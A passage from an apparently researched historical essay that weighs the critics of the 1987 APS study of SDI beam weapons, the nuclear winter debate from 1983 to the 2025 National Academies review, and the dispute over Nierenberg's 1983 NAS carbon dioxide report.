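| Housekeeping power for one satellite | 100 to 700 kW | A few kW; little over 10 for the largest | About 100 kW | 50 kW |
| Power of an excimer laser | 1,000 MW | 6 MW | 1,000 MW | 6 MW for each of ten lasers |

Housekeeping power is the electricity that a satellite uses to control its temperature, point itself and run its computers and radios. The study group thought that each of perhaps a hundred stations would need 100 kilowatts or more, and therefore its own nuclear reactor. Wood and Canavan answered that this estimate was too high by a factor of 10 to 100, because the SDI designs included no radars and the mirrors would need cooling only during the few minutes of a battle. Representative Henry Hyde circulated a *National Review* column that put the error at a factor of 30. That number may have come from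 a different item on Wood and Canavan's list, the electricity for a particle beam, where the two figures, 1,000 megawatts and 30 megawatts, differ by a factor of 33.

Physics Today put the difference on housekeeping power at a factor of about 2, and called it a reasonable disagreement because nobody had done a detailed study. The study group now spoke of about 100 kilowatts, and SDIO's own officials had told it 50. Canavan declared the matter closed because 50 kilowatts was still only tens of thousands of watts, but that figure was nearly five times what he and Wood had allowed in May for the largest satellites. The two sides still disagreed about reactors, because the study group thought that large solar panels would be easy to attack and that radiation would wear them out over ten years.

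The critics were right about the chemical laser's power. The summary gave it as 200 kilowatts, while a later chapter correctly gave more than one megawatt. According to Physics Today, the group had started with the right number, and SDIO changed it during the security review. SDIO relented after *Aviation Week* printed the true figure, and the group then corrected the chapter but forgot the summary. SDIO maintained that it had commented only on classification and that the editing was the society's responsibility. The group fixed the mistake before the study appeared in *Reviews of Modern Physics* that July, and added that the laser could not be scaled up much further, so engineers would have to start again from a different design.

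The largest error that Wood and Canavan had alleged in May, a factor of 160 for the excimer laser, came mostly from different assumptions. Canavan divided the targets among ten lasers, while the study group assigned them all to one, which accounts for a factor of ten. The rest comes from the size of the spot of light on the missile. Canavan took a radius of 10 centimetres from a formula in the report. The study's leaders said that this was the minimum for a valid laboratory test, and that after the beam had travelled a long way via relay mirrors, the spot would cover at least ten to twenty times the area. Their explanation is convincing, but Patel had given a different one in June, when he said that the passage was about X-rays and needed a clearer heading, so Canavan can hardly be blamed for misreading it.

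Seitz had called the report worthless, but SDIO called its technical chapters "an objective independent appraisal" and planned to measure its own progress against them. The critics had a stronger case against the report's estimate of a decade. SDIO complained that the report contained no analysis to justify the figure, and Petras Avizonis, the study group's member from the Air Force laboratory, agreed. He told the *Albuquerque Tribune* that it was a great overgeneralisation, because the group had not tried to work out a schedule item by item. He also stressed that the study had found no law of physics that ruled the weapons out. Yet Wood and Canavan wrote in their statement that decade-long timescales came as no surprise to people in the field.

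### What the Council added

The day after the report came out, the APS Council, the society's governing body, adopted its own statement, which summarised the study's findings and called for "no early commitment to the deployment of SDI components". The Council argued that even a few warheads getting through would cause unprecedented suffering, that a reliable defence was decades away if it ever came, and that building parts of one too soon would waste money and talent.

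Seitz's criticism was much stronger here. Any early deployment would use projectiles, which the study had not covered, so the Council had no technical work of its own to support its advice. Fourteen of the study's 17 members also objected. In an open letter, *The APS Council and the DEW study*, Avizonis, Bloembergen and colleagues (1987) protested at being included in statements on "matters neither we nor they studied". Bloembergen and Patel both signed it. The members had agreed on a unanimous text only by leaving out everything political, and the Council had printed its political views on the same page as their findings.

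Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist, wrote to support them. He had led an APS study of nuclear reactor accidents, and when he presented it, the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked him four times whether to change the rules for emergency planning. Each time Wilson replied that his group had not considered the matter in detail. He kept his opinions to himself for another six months, and believed that people read the report as a result.

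Val Fitch, the society's president, answered that the Council had been planning a statement for more than two years, had waited for the study, and met too rarely to wait much longer. He had seen only one mention of the statement in the press. But he conceded that it might have been better not to restate the study's conclusions, and that the timing may have helped people who wanted to discredit them.

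### The institute's plan for the 1990s

The institute's technical panel had published its own report earlier in 1987, on the question that the APS study left out. A year later, the institute listed the panel's members as Seitz, Jastrow, Nierenberg and two company executives. One was a vice president of the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas who had been SDI's director of systems, and the other was president of the engineering firm W. J. Schafer Associates. A former assistant to the director of SDI advised the panel. They knew the programme well, but none was a known opponent of it.

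The panel proposed three layers, according to the Heritage Foundation. Between 1,100 and 2,200 satellites would carry 11,000 small homing rockets, which would stop 76 per cent of Soviet warheads in the boost phase. On the ground, 10,000 interceptors would target warheads in space and 3,000 more would target them in the atmosphere. The defence would cost about 121 billion dollars, twice the central estimate in the 1985 booklet. Even if it worked as planned and stopped 90 per cent of an attack by 10,000 warheads, 1,000 would arrive. The panel replied that the Soviet Union would need 19 times as many warheads to be confident of success. The booklet had made the same appeal to deterrence.

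Livermore, where Wood worked, was less hopeful. In August 1987, *Space guns will not shield US from missiles, defense lab says* (Kaplan, 1987) described a report from the laboratory which concluded that the orbiting weapons planned for the mid-1990s would not be an effective shield, and that the country would need many more of them. The report assessed the administration's plan, not the institute's, so it doesn't directly contradict the figure of 11,000. It does show that the UCS was not alone in doubting projectiles.

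The two sides also disagreed about software. In 1988 the institute wrote that SDI would need between four and six million lines of code, and that software was the one part of the system that engineers could test fully, because simulators could send it more missiles and decoys than the Soviet Union could ever build. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) warned in its report that year of a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically on its first use in a real war. OTA's position is stronger, because a simulator can multiply the attacks its designers have imagined, but an enemy would look for one they have not imagined. As usual, OTA had listened to more than sceptics, and the firms in its acknowledgements included W. J. Schafer.

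### What became of the shield

In May 1990 the administration was still asking Congress for research money in SDIO's *1990 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative*. The leading design by then was Brilliant Pebbles, a swarm of small interceptors that would each carry their own sensors and so would not need a separate fleet of satellites to direct them. Opposition in Congress and lack of interest in the Clinton administration ended it, according to Baucom's *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (2004). FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile-defence programme, as more or less Brilliant Pebbles 35 years later. The APS also returned to the subject with a second panel, led by Daniel Kleppner of MIT and Frederick Lamb of the University of Illinois, which included members from Sandia and Los Alamos. Barton,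 Falcone and colleagues presented its findings in *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems*.

As the study group had forecast, nobody could make an informed decision to deploy beam weapons ten years after its report. But the forecast was cautious, and the end of the Cold War made the research much less urgent. The Heritage Foundation had expected deployment to start as early as 1994 and take five to seven years. None of the three layers was deployed on that schedule, but politicians stopped the work before engineers could show whether the projectiles would have performed as the institute claimed.

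In 1988 the institute wrongly predicted that by 1995 the Soviet Union would have a nationwide missile defence and clear military superiority. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Both camps were also wrong about arms control. The UCS advertisement had claimed that the mere existence of a Star Wars plan "automatically escalates the arms race", and the Heritage Foundation had written in March 1987 that Moscow would show no real interest in reducing its offensive forces while SDI was still in development. In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles.

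## Who rebutted nuclear winter, and were they right?

Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a warning about the climatic effects of nuclear war three months before he signed the UCS report against missile defence. They calculated that smoke from burning cities could darken and freeze much of the Northern Hemisphere, including countries that had stayed out of the war. Atmospheric scientists redid the calculation and lowered its most extreme figures. Strategists and political writers also attacked the theory, often without addressing the physics. Oreskes counts the Marshall Institute's founders among the attackers, but there is little record of the institute itself taking part in the dispute.

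### From burning cities to failed harvests

Paul Crutzen and John Birks had drawn attention to the smoke in the journal *Ambio* in 1982. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, then adapted their computer models of the effects of volcanic eruptions to a nuclear war. Their paper, *Nuclear winter* (1983), came out in *Science* on 23 December.

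A nuclear explosion gives off a pulse of heat that can ignite materials kilometres away, and its blast wave starts more fires in the rubble. Where there is enough to burn, separate fires may merge into a firestorm, whose rising column of hot air carries soot upward. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, explains that what follows depends largely on how high the soot rises. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but it can stay for years in the stratosphere, where air hardly mixes vertically. The soot absorbs sunlight, which darkens the ground below and warms the surrounding air, lifting the soot higher. The land cools quickly and the oceans slowly, rainfall decreases, and crops fail.

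TTAPS considered a war of more than 10,000 explosions with a total force of 5,000 megatons, which they thought could produce over 200 million tonnes of smoke. Spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, that is only about 0.8 grams above each square metre. But soot blocks light exponentially, because each thin layer removes the same fraction of whatever light reaches it. In its simplest form, the share that gets through is

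e^(−am)

where m is the mass of smoke above a square metre and a is the area of light that one gram blocks. If 0.8 grams lets through 3 per cent of the light, half as much smoke lets through 17 per cent and a quarter as much lets through 42 per cent. Doubling the smoke makes little practical difference, because the ground is already almost dark. The forecast therefore depended heavily on how much soot the fires would make and how much of it would stay up, and nobody had measured either in a nuclear war.

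The group found that average light levels could fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C, a drop of 30 to 35°C in the interior of the continents. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column. It had no winds to bring warm air from the sea, and no seasons because it used the average sunlight for the year. The group called the results "necessarily imprecise" in the abstract.

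### Announced before publication

Sagan was less cautious in public. In the autumn of 1983, before the *Science* paper appeared, he described the danger in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, and at a conference in Washington with a satellite link to Soviet scientists. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) cited the paper as "in press" and urged the superpowers to cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their current size. The conference got more coverage than its organisers might have expected. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), one of its promoters thought that reporters needed something else to write about after returning from the American invasion of Grenada, where the military had restricted what they could cover.

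Other scientists resented Sagan for using his fame as an advocate, as Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* recounts. George Rathjens of MIT called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public in my memory". In 1986 the climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* that the subject had "become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". Both quotations appear in a letter by Russell Seitz, reproduced in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), and Seitz had a motive to collect them. Still, critics were right to complain about the timing. Sagan's group had circulated a draft among specialists in the spring of 1983, but millions of people read the conclusion, along with a disarmament policy, before they or most scientists could read the paper.

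The nuclear winter calculation was less eccentric than the complaints suggest. A study inside the Livermore weapons laboratory found that a full-scale war could cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by at least 90 per cent and cool continental areas by up to 30°C. The study became public only about forty years later, in a National Security Archive briefing that ohomen171 (2024) reposted. Edward Teller, Livermore's most famous physicist, told the public throughout the 1980s how uncertain such forecasts were.

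### Autumn instead of winter

The most important revision came from climate modellers. In June, *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) reported work at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado with a three-dimensional model, in which winds could carry some of the oceans' stored heat inland. Shortform's *Nuclear Winter Theory and Merchants of Doubt*, a second-hand summary, gives the paper's estimate of the cooling as 10 to 20°C, and people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". A drop of that size in the growing season would still ruin harvests. The paper appeared in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had made his case for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, so the correction reached some of the same readers.

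Their figure didn't settle the matter. Other researchers found that sunlight would heat the smoke and make it rise, even if the fires had not carried it into the stratosphere. Some three-dimensional calculations still showed land temperatures falling by up to 35°C within a week in the warm half of the year, though much depended on the season and the density of the smoke. To get better data, the Forest Service, NASA and the Defense Department burned 600 acres of forest near Los Angeles in late 1986 and flew aircraft through the smoke to measure its volume and how much light it blocked (Science Musings, 1986). The test could answer only part of the question, because it burned a forest rather than a city.

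In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), the original five described their 1983 numbers as first-order estimates and listed the assumptions behind them. By then the NAS, the World Meteorological Organization and an international council of scientific unions had all made their own assessments. In a passage of *Merchants of Doubt* reproduced by LitCharts, Oreskes and Conway conclude that scientists had narrowed the range of estimates and broadly agreed on a significant cooling lasting weeks to months, perhaps longer. They count the episode as science working as it should, which seems right about the research but makes the agreement sound firmer than it has since proved.

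### Critics who left the physics alone

In March 1985 the Pentagon accepted that a nuclear war might cause a deep freeze but saw no reason to change its strategy. Sagan told two House subcommittees that the Pentagon's study would earn "a 'D,' or maybe a 'C minus'" as a student's paper, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter also largely did not dispute the central finding. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Winter and Twisted Logic*, he objected to people who combined the theory with a strategy of deterring war by threatening to kill civilians. He could make that argument even if every temperature in the *Science* paper was correct, because a climate model can't show which targets a government ought to threaten.

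Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer", but he too stopped short of denying that the climate might cool. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that he argued there were too many unknowns to be sure. This was true, and the TTAPS paper had said so in its abstract. But it was a poor reason for complacency, because the unknowns could have made the outcome worse as well as better.

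### Russell Seitz pronounces the theory dead

The fiercest attack came from Russell Seitz, a Harvard physicist, in the autumn 1986 issue of *The National Interest*, a conservative quarterly. He was a cousin of the institute's chairman, Frederick Seitz, according to bleu255's *1986 The National Interest fall issue with Russell Seitz*. A version for the *Wall Street Journal*, Russell Seitz's *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (1986), opened with Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence, then declared that the theory "has been laid to rest". In *The National Interest* he took Emanuel's phrase, a "notorious lack of scientific integrity", and called it the cause of the theory's death.

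Russell Seitz had good reason to challenge the claim that a war of only 100 megatons could cause a nuclear winter. That is one-fiftieth the size of the 5,000-megaton war, and Sagan had suggested that a purely tactical war in Europe might reach it. Later work by some of the scientists who had studied nuclear winter in the 1980s partly supports Seitz. They found that a war between India and Pakistan would cool the planet enough to do serious harm, but they did not call the result a nuclear winter.

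Russell Seitz was wrong to say that the whole theory had died. The milder models of 1986 still predicted enough cooling to destroy crops. According to LitCharts' *Russell Seitz*, which summarises Oreskes and Conway, he treated the simplifications in the TTAPS model as proof that the research was illegitimate. Every climate model simplifies, and modellers can test a simplification by putting back what it leaves out and seeing how much the answer changes. Thompson and Schneider had done this for the winds. Other modellers could then repeat their work with more smoke, or with smoke that rose higher, and some of them found a larger drop in temperature. Seitz judged the theory and its authors but gave no temperature estimate of his own that anyone could check.

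The two articles came out within a few months of each other, and a newspaper reader could easily confuse them. Readers who don't know how often scientists revise their estimates may also take a revision as an admission of defeat. Sagan had made this more likely by taking the first estimate to the public himself. If he had waited for the three-dimensional models, the public might have first heard an estimate of 10 to 20°C of cooling, which would have been alarming enough.

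### What the institute did

The institute's part is hard to document. Oreskes writes that its founders began to challenge the evidence for nuclear winter in the mid-1980s, using the methods they had developed to defend SDI, but she doesn't name any institute publication on it. LitCharts' *Merchants of Doubt* says that both Seitzes attacked Sagan's research on the institute's behalf, but also cites no document. The bleu255 page claims that the institute paid for part of Russell Seitz's article. That would be the most direct link, but the claim needs better support than an undated web page.

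In The New Yorker's *The Atomic Origins of Climate Science* (2017), the historian Jill Lepore argues that people who disputed nuclear winter built institutions that later challenged global warming. The Marshall Institute, which began by defending SDI, fits this account only loosely, and the best-documented critics of nuclear winter worked at Livermore, at the Pentagon or as independent writers. The institute's founders certainly disliked Sagan's politics, and one or more of them may have encouraged the attack on nuclear winter, but the record doesn't show that the institute led it.

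### The argument since 2007

Research on nuclear winter dwindled after the 1980s, and Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) traces the decline. The research revived in 2007, when university scientists, several of them veterans of the first debate, ran modern climate models. They calculated that even with the smaller arsenals of the time, an American–Russian war could cool the earth as much as the coldest part of the last ice age. In 2019 another team repeated the TTAPS exercise with two climate models, one from the Goddard Institute for Space Studies.

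Scientists from the weapons laboratories have disputed such results since 2018, when Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos published their own calculation of the fires in a regional war. They do not expect severe climatic effects. Both camps largely agree that the planet would cool if enough soot reached the stratosphere, but they disagree about how much would. Schiff reports in *Nuclear Winter Update* that satellites tracked smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 as it heated up and climbed through the stratosphere. That supports the claim that smoke can rise this way, but it can't show how much soot a modern city would produce.

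The National Academies' committee reviewed this literature without running any models of its own, and largely declined to say which group was more credible. It found that uncertainties accumulate along the chain from explosion to harvest, and that some of the largest concern fires and their smoke. Researchers know too little about what modern cities contain, how rubble burns, how high the smoke would rise and how quickly rain would wash it out. If the amount of fuel, the share that burns, the soot from each tonne and the fraction that reaches the stratosphere were each uncertain by a factor of two, the soot in the stratosphere could be anywhere from a sixteenth of the central estimate to sixteen times it.

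The committee also faulted many earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, and some for assuming that a country would fire its entire arsenal, when about half was more likely. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. At a public briefing, its members urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported. They want several teams to run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists have done for decades.

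Ross, a historian, thinks employers explain much of the disagreement. In his view, Livermore and Los Alamos benefit from a strategy that keeps open the option of striking first, and nuclear winter would make a first strike suicidal even if the enemy never fired back. He also accepts that university scientists had political aims and that criticism of their work can be sound. Livermore's own study from the 1980s doesn't fit his explanation well, because it found nearly as much cooling as Sagan did. A stronger complaint is that laboratory scientists don't work with the university modellers, who learn about the laboratories' work from conferences and publications. Even so, the two groups now argue partly in the same journals. Alan Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen answered the Los Alamos paper in 2019 in the *Journal of Geophysical Research*, which had published it. A United Nations panel is due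 to report in 2027. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the panel's study, and the United States abstained.

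## Did Nierenberg's 1983 academy report play down climate change?

In October 1983, two months before the nuclear winter paper appeared in *Science*, a committee chaired by William Nierenberg published a study of nearly 500 pages on carbon dioxide for the NAS. The committee expected the planet to warm but did not recommend an immediate move away from fossil fuels. Two groups of authors later went through Nierenberg's papers at the Scripps Institution and reached opposite conclusions about him. Oreskes, Conway and the historian Matthew Shindell argued in *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008) that he had recast an agreed danger as a matter of adapting to change. Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel replied in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (2010) that he had reported what the whole committee thought. Their first author, Nicolas Nierenberg, is the chairman's son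 and had a personal stake in the answer, but he and his co-authors cite a document for nearly every step.

If Oreskes and her co-authors are right, Nierenberg was weakening a scientific warning from inside the NAS a year before he helped found the institute, but if his son is right, he belonged to the scientific mainstream in 1983 and left it later.

### Two warnings in 1979

JASON is a group of scientists who meet every year to advise the US government, mostly on defence. In 1977 some of its members took up climate out of curiosity, without a sponsor. Two years later MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues (1979) presented the results of a simple climate model in *The Long Term Impact of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide on Climate*. Nierenberg was one of the eleven authors. They expected the carbon dioxide in the air to double by about 2035 if fossil fuel use kept growing at 4.3 per cent a year, a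 rate at which the world would burn more than ten times as much fuel in 2035 as in 1979. Slower growth would delay the doubling to between 2040 and 2060. They calculated that a doubling would warm the planet by 2 to 3°C on average, with about 10°C at the poles and only 0.7°C at the equator.

Many climate specialists thought the model too simple. Gordon MacDonald, the geophysicist who led the work, still cited the danger of climate change when he argued in the *Washington Post* against President Carter's $88 billion plan to make liquid fuel from coal and shale. Such fuels release more carbon dioxide than ordinary ones. Senator Abraham Ribicoff noticed the article and asked the NAS for guidance.

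The academy turned to Jule Charney, a meteorologist at MIT, whose group met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1979. The Climate Research Board's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), usually known as the Charney report, put the likely warming at 2 to 3.5°C. The group looked for a physical effect that earlier researchers had missed and that might make the warming negligible, but found none. They thought the oceans might delay the warming by several decades, and they did not try to forecast its effects on society.

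### How Congress shaped the committee

In June 1980 Congress passed the Energy Security Act, which set up a corporation to promote synthetic fuels, with a goal of two million barrels a day by 1992. To satisfy Ribicoff and others, the act also required the NAS to study the effects of the extra carbon dioxide, including the economic and social ones. The academy gave much of the economic and social work to the economists William Nordhaus of Yale and Thomas Schelling of Harvard, who both later won the Nobel Prize in economics. Schelling had just led a smaller academy panel on the same questions, with Nierenberg as a member. That panel wrote in the spring of 1980, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."

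The committee's physical scientists included the climate modeller Joseph Smagorinsky and Roger Revelle, who had preceded Nierenberg at Scripps and chaired a 1977 academy study of energy and climate. Another member, the ecologist George Woodwell, had helped to found several environmental organisations. Most of the work stopped for lack of money at the end of 1980 and resumed only after the White House science office approved the funds the following June.

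The National Research Council's *Changing Climate* (1983) has separately signed chapters, because no committee member was an expert on the whole subject. Nordhaus and Gary Yohe wrote the chapter on future emissions. They gave low, medium and high values to population growth, economic growth, the ease of switching fuels and other quantities, and ran many combinations to see how likely each outcome was, whereas many earlier forecasters had simply extended a past growth rate. In their average case, carbon dioxide reached 600 parts per million, a nominal doubling, around 2070, which was 35 years later than in JASON's high-growth case.

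The sharpest scientific disagreement was about forests. Woodwell thought that the land, mainly through deforestation, was releasing between 1.8 and 4.7 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and several colleagues thought this far too much. A higher figure implied that each future tonne of carbon from coal would raise the concentration in the air by less. If fossil fuels emit 5 billion tonnes a year and are the only source, and the air gains 3 billion, then 60 per cent of the carbon stays in the air. If forests add another 2 billion and the air still gains 3 billion, the share is only 43 per cent. The committee settled on about 2 billion tonnes for the land. Later research found that the land was absorbing more carbon than it released, and Woodwell eventually admitted he had been wrong.

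Smagorinsky's chapter mostly reprinted the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1982), his own panel's update of the Charney report, which put the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 4.5°C. Revelle expected the sea to rise by about 70 centimetres over the next hundred years, well below earlier estimates of 144 to 217 centimetres, but he warned that it might rise much faster in the following centuries as ice melted in Antarctica. Paul Waggoner, who wrote about agriculture, foresaw little harm to American farming apart from a possible shortage of irrigation water. Schelling wrote alone about welfare and policy. He asked which coasts people could protect and whether they would migrate, and stressed that in fifty or a hundred years the world might be very different and have different problems.

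A ninety-page synthesis, preceded by a short executive summary, drew these chapters together. The committee was "deeply concerned" about changes of this size and wrote, "We may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined". It called for more research, including on alternative fuels, and suggested that other greenhouse gases might be easier to control than carbon dioxide. Nierenberg called the conclusions conservative and said he wanted "concern, but not panic".

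### Two reports in one week

Two days before the committee's report came out, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?*, by Stephen Seidel and Dale Keyes. NBC covered the EPA report on its evening news. The forecasts in the two reports compare as follows.

| Question | Nierenberg's committee | EPA |
|---|---|---|
| When does carbon dioxide double? | Around 2070 in the average case | By 2060 |
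| How much warming? | 1.5 to 4.5°C for a doubling, probably in the lower part of the range | 2°C by about 2040, more than 5°C by 2100 |
| How far does the sea rise? | About 70 cm in the next hundred years | 48 to 380 cm by 2100 |
| What should the government do now? | Expand research and develop alternatives | Expand research, especially on adapting to a warmer climate |

Nicolas Nierenberg and colleagues call the two reports' scientific conclusions "very different", which overstates the gap. Their dates for a doubling of carbon dioxide are only about ten years apart, and the committee's figure for sea level rise falls within the EPA's range. The EPA's temperature projections were much more alarming. But Seidel and Keyes calculated that even a ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would only cut the warming from 5°C to 3.5°C, and they rejected it as politically and economically infeasible.

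Smagorinsky told an audience in Ohio that the EPA was "hell-bent on coming up with spectacular numbers". George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, called the EPA's report "unwarranted and unnecessarily alarmist" and endorsed the academy's. *The Unwarranted and Alarmist Report*, from the online notes to *The Parrot and the Igloo*, a book hostile to Nierenberg, reports Keyworth's response. The administration had good reason to welcome a cautious report, since in 1981 it had planned deep cuts to carbon dioxide research. Henry Shaw of Exxon later cited *Changing Climate* at an industry conference as evidence that society had enough time to adapt.

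The committee therefore lent credibility to people who wanted to do nothing. But Keyworth and Shaw could have used an honest report this way as easily as a slanted one, so their use of it is little evidence of what the chairman intended.

### The case against the chairman

Oreskes, Conway and Shindell argue that Nierenberg accepted that the planet would warm but "rejected the interpretation that it would be a problem". By 1980, in their view, physical scientists were coming to agree that carbon dioxide was a serious threat. They say Nierenberg disagreed and used his position to present climate change as one more change that humans could adapt to, as they had in the past.

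Oreskes and her co-authors name Nierenberg's conservative politics and his place on Reagan's transition team as reasons for his appointment, and find it striking that such a committee included two economists. They say that he repeatedly suggested in meetings that warming was not a serious concern, and that his main tactic was to rely on the economists' arguments. Schelling assumed that the important changes would come after the lifetimes of the people then making decisions. Oreskes and her co-authors say the physical scientists did not believe this.

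They also compare the synthesis with the chapters. They argue that the synthesis took the more hopeful view wherever the evidence was uncertain, and they give carbon dioxide levels, deforestation, weather modification and temperature as examples. Their article is named after Dr Pangloss, Voltaire's incurable optimist. The body of the report warned that the effects could divide nations. The synthesis, oddly, ended by saying that carbon dioxide had brought scientists of many countries together and might encourage cooperation on other matters. The article comments drily that carbon dioxide could evidently lead to world peace. The synthesis did concede that carbon dioxide "may be a worrisome issue for mankind", but in the same sentence called it "in some respects a healthy issue for scientists and people".

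Their other main source is Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist who reviewed the draft. He wrote that the whole report gave an impression of "let's cool it". They found no record of a reply to him and concluded that the committee had ignored his review.

They see all this as the first step towards the challenges to climate science itself in which Nierenberg later took part.

### The son's reply

Nicolas Nierenberg and colleagues found several mistakes in this account. Verner Suomi, the chairman of the academy's Climate Research Board, asked Nierenberg to lead the preliminary work in October 1979. The board formally made him chairman in September 1980, two months before Reagan's election, when Carter was president and Democrats controlled both houses of Congress, so a place on Reagan's transition team cannot explain either decision. The committee included economists because Congress had asked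 about economic effects.

The 2008 article also gives the wrong subject for a letter Nierenberg wrote in 1978. The letter was about a national climate plan, but the article's main text treats it as a comment on the Charney report, which did not yet exist. The article's evidence that he kept raising doubts in meetings is one discussion of a theory of ocean circulation. According to the minutes, Nierenberg called the theory speculative and said that most oceanographers disagreed with it. Oreskes and her co-authors attributed the second remark to the rest of the committee, as if they were correcting him.

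The most technical charge concerns how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide. The executive summary describes warming in the lower part of the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C as more probable, and the 2008 article says that Nierenberg put this in without evidence. It came from a panel under Gunter Weller, which wrote the chapter on detecting climate change. The panel compared the warming so far with the rise in carbon dioxide so far. In a simplified form of that comparison,

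sensitivity = observed warming ÷ log₂(C/C₀)

where C is the present concentration, C₀ is the concentration before industry, and the logarithm counts doublings. In the early 1980s the air held about 340 parts per million. If it had started at 300, it had gone through 0.18 of a doubling, but if it had started at 265 the figure is 0.36. The same observed warming then implies only half the sensitivity. Another member, Leonard Machta, thought the starting level might have been as low as 265. Weller's panel concluded that if it was well below 300, and nothing else had interfered with the climate, the sensitivity had to be below about 3°C.

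The claim was reasonable, and Nierenberg had not invented it. But it depended on conditions and needed to allow for the delay that Charney's group had warned about, because the oceans warm slowly and make the climate look less sensitive than it is. In 2007 the IPCC put the most likely value of climate sensitivity between 2 and 3°C based on observations, and gave 3°C as its overall best estimate.

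Nicolas Nierenberg and his co-authors trace the other supposedly hopeful passages to the chapters. The synthesis took its carbon dioxide levels from Nordhaus and Yohe and its deforestation figures from Woodwell. It was, if anything, gloomier about sea level than Revelle's chapter, because it added that even a 70-centimetre rise could cause trouble through erosion, storm surges and salt in groundwater.

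The reply is less convincing when it says that the chapters could hardly conflict because each had a different topic. The question of whether to worry about harm in 2080 affects all of them, and Schelling's answer set the tone for readers who wanted to know what to do. Nordhaus and Yohe made a good case in the National Academy of Sciences volume that prudent policy needs the full range of possible paths and the likelihood of each, not only the most likely outcome. If damage rises with the square of the warming, for example, equal chances of 1.5, 3 and 4.5°C mean about 17 per cent more harm on average than a certain 3°C. A summary that favours the lower half of the range can be faithful to the climate data and still leave policymakers underestimating the risk.

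### What scientists had agreed on

The two sides mean different things by "consensus". Both agree that by 1980 most climate scientists expected more carbon dioxide to warm the planet. Nierenberg, who had signed the JASON report, expected this too.

Scientists were less united about the harm. In 1977 the *Overview and Recommendations* of *Energy and Climate*, Revelle's academy study, stated that food production in some countries could suffer severely, and that the world might have to reverse the growth in its use of fossil fuels if further research confirmed the danger. Suomi wrote in his foreword to the Charney report that waiting to see might mean waiting too long. A study for the Department of Energy called the probable outcome "beyond human experience". But the JASON report said that warming "will not necessarily lead to improved living conditions everywhere", which seems to assume that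 readers might expect an improvement. Oreskes and her co-authors attribute part of that passage to Nierenberg, while his son thinks that MacDonald, as first author, more probably wrote it, but neither side has proof.

There was no consensus for cutting emissions. The JASON report said the uncertainties were so great that "now is not the proper moment to undertake far-reaching actions". Charney's group proposed no policy, and participants at an international meeting in Villach, Austria, judged it premature to plan the control of carbon dioxide. MacDonald and Woodwell did want the government to stop making things worse by subsidising synthetic fuel, but that programme was dead by the time the committee reported.

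The reply is therefore right about policy, and it answers the complaint that the committee should have told the government to burn less coal because scientists had already agreed that it should. It doesn't answer the main accusation, that Nierenberg rejected the idea that warming was a problem. The best evidence on that is the text of *Changing Climate*, which does not support the accusation as Oreskes and her co-authors phrase it. In his preface, Nierenberg put carbon dioxide among the problems so important that people should not ignore them "until the fog lifts". A chairman who thought warming was not a problem is unlikely to have written this, or to have let his committee declare itself deeply concerned.

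### What the reviewers and members said

More than twenty people reviewed the draft, but the 2008 article discusses only one of them, Weinberg. According to Nicolas Nierenberg and colleagues, all but two of the outside reviewers thought the balance was about right. One of the two was Weinberg, who had spent his career on nuclear power and wanted the committee to recommend it prominently. The other complained that the committee had missed a chance to reassure people. This reviewer listed the committee's findings that farming, water supplies and coasts faced no insurmountable problems for decades or longer, and wanted the synthesis to present them as a radical change in scientists' understanding.

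These two critics wanted opposite things, but they agreed that the findings were reassuring. Weinberg's interest in reactors doesn't make him wrong about the tone. His review is still weak evidence that Nierenberg misrepresented his colleagues, because Weinberg was criticising the whole report, including the chapters the scientists wrote and signed themselves.

The committee's minutes are better evidence, since they record what members said before anyone had drafted the synthesis. In March 1982 the group agreed that "talk about mitigation is premature". That spring Revelle told the Climate Research Board that the effects on rain-fed agriculture were likely to be beneficial, though he worried that models did not deal properly with extreme events. He had also led a workshop which concluded that the West Antarctic ice sheet was very unlikely to disappear in less than 200 years. Revelle was not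 an economist and had been studying carbon dioxide for decades, so his remarks make it hard to believe that the committee's scientists were alarmed and that its chairman sided with the economists against them.

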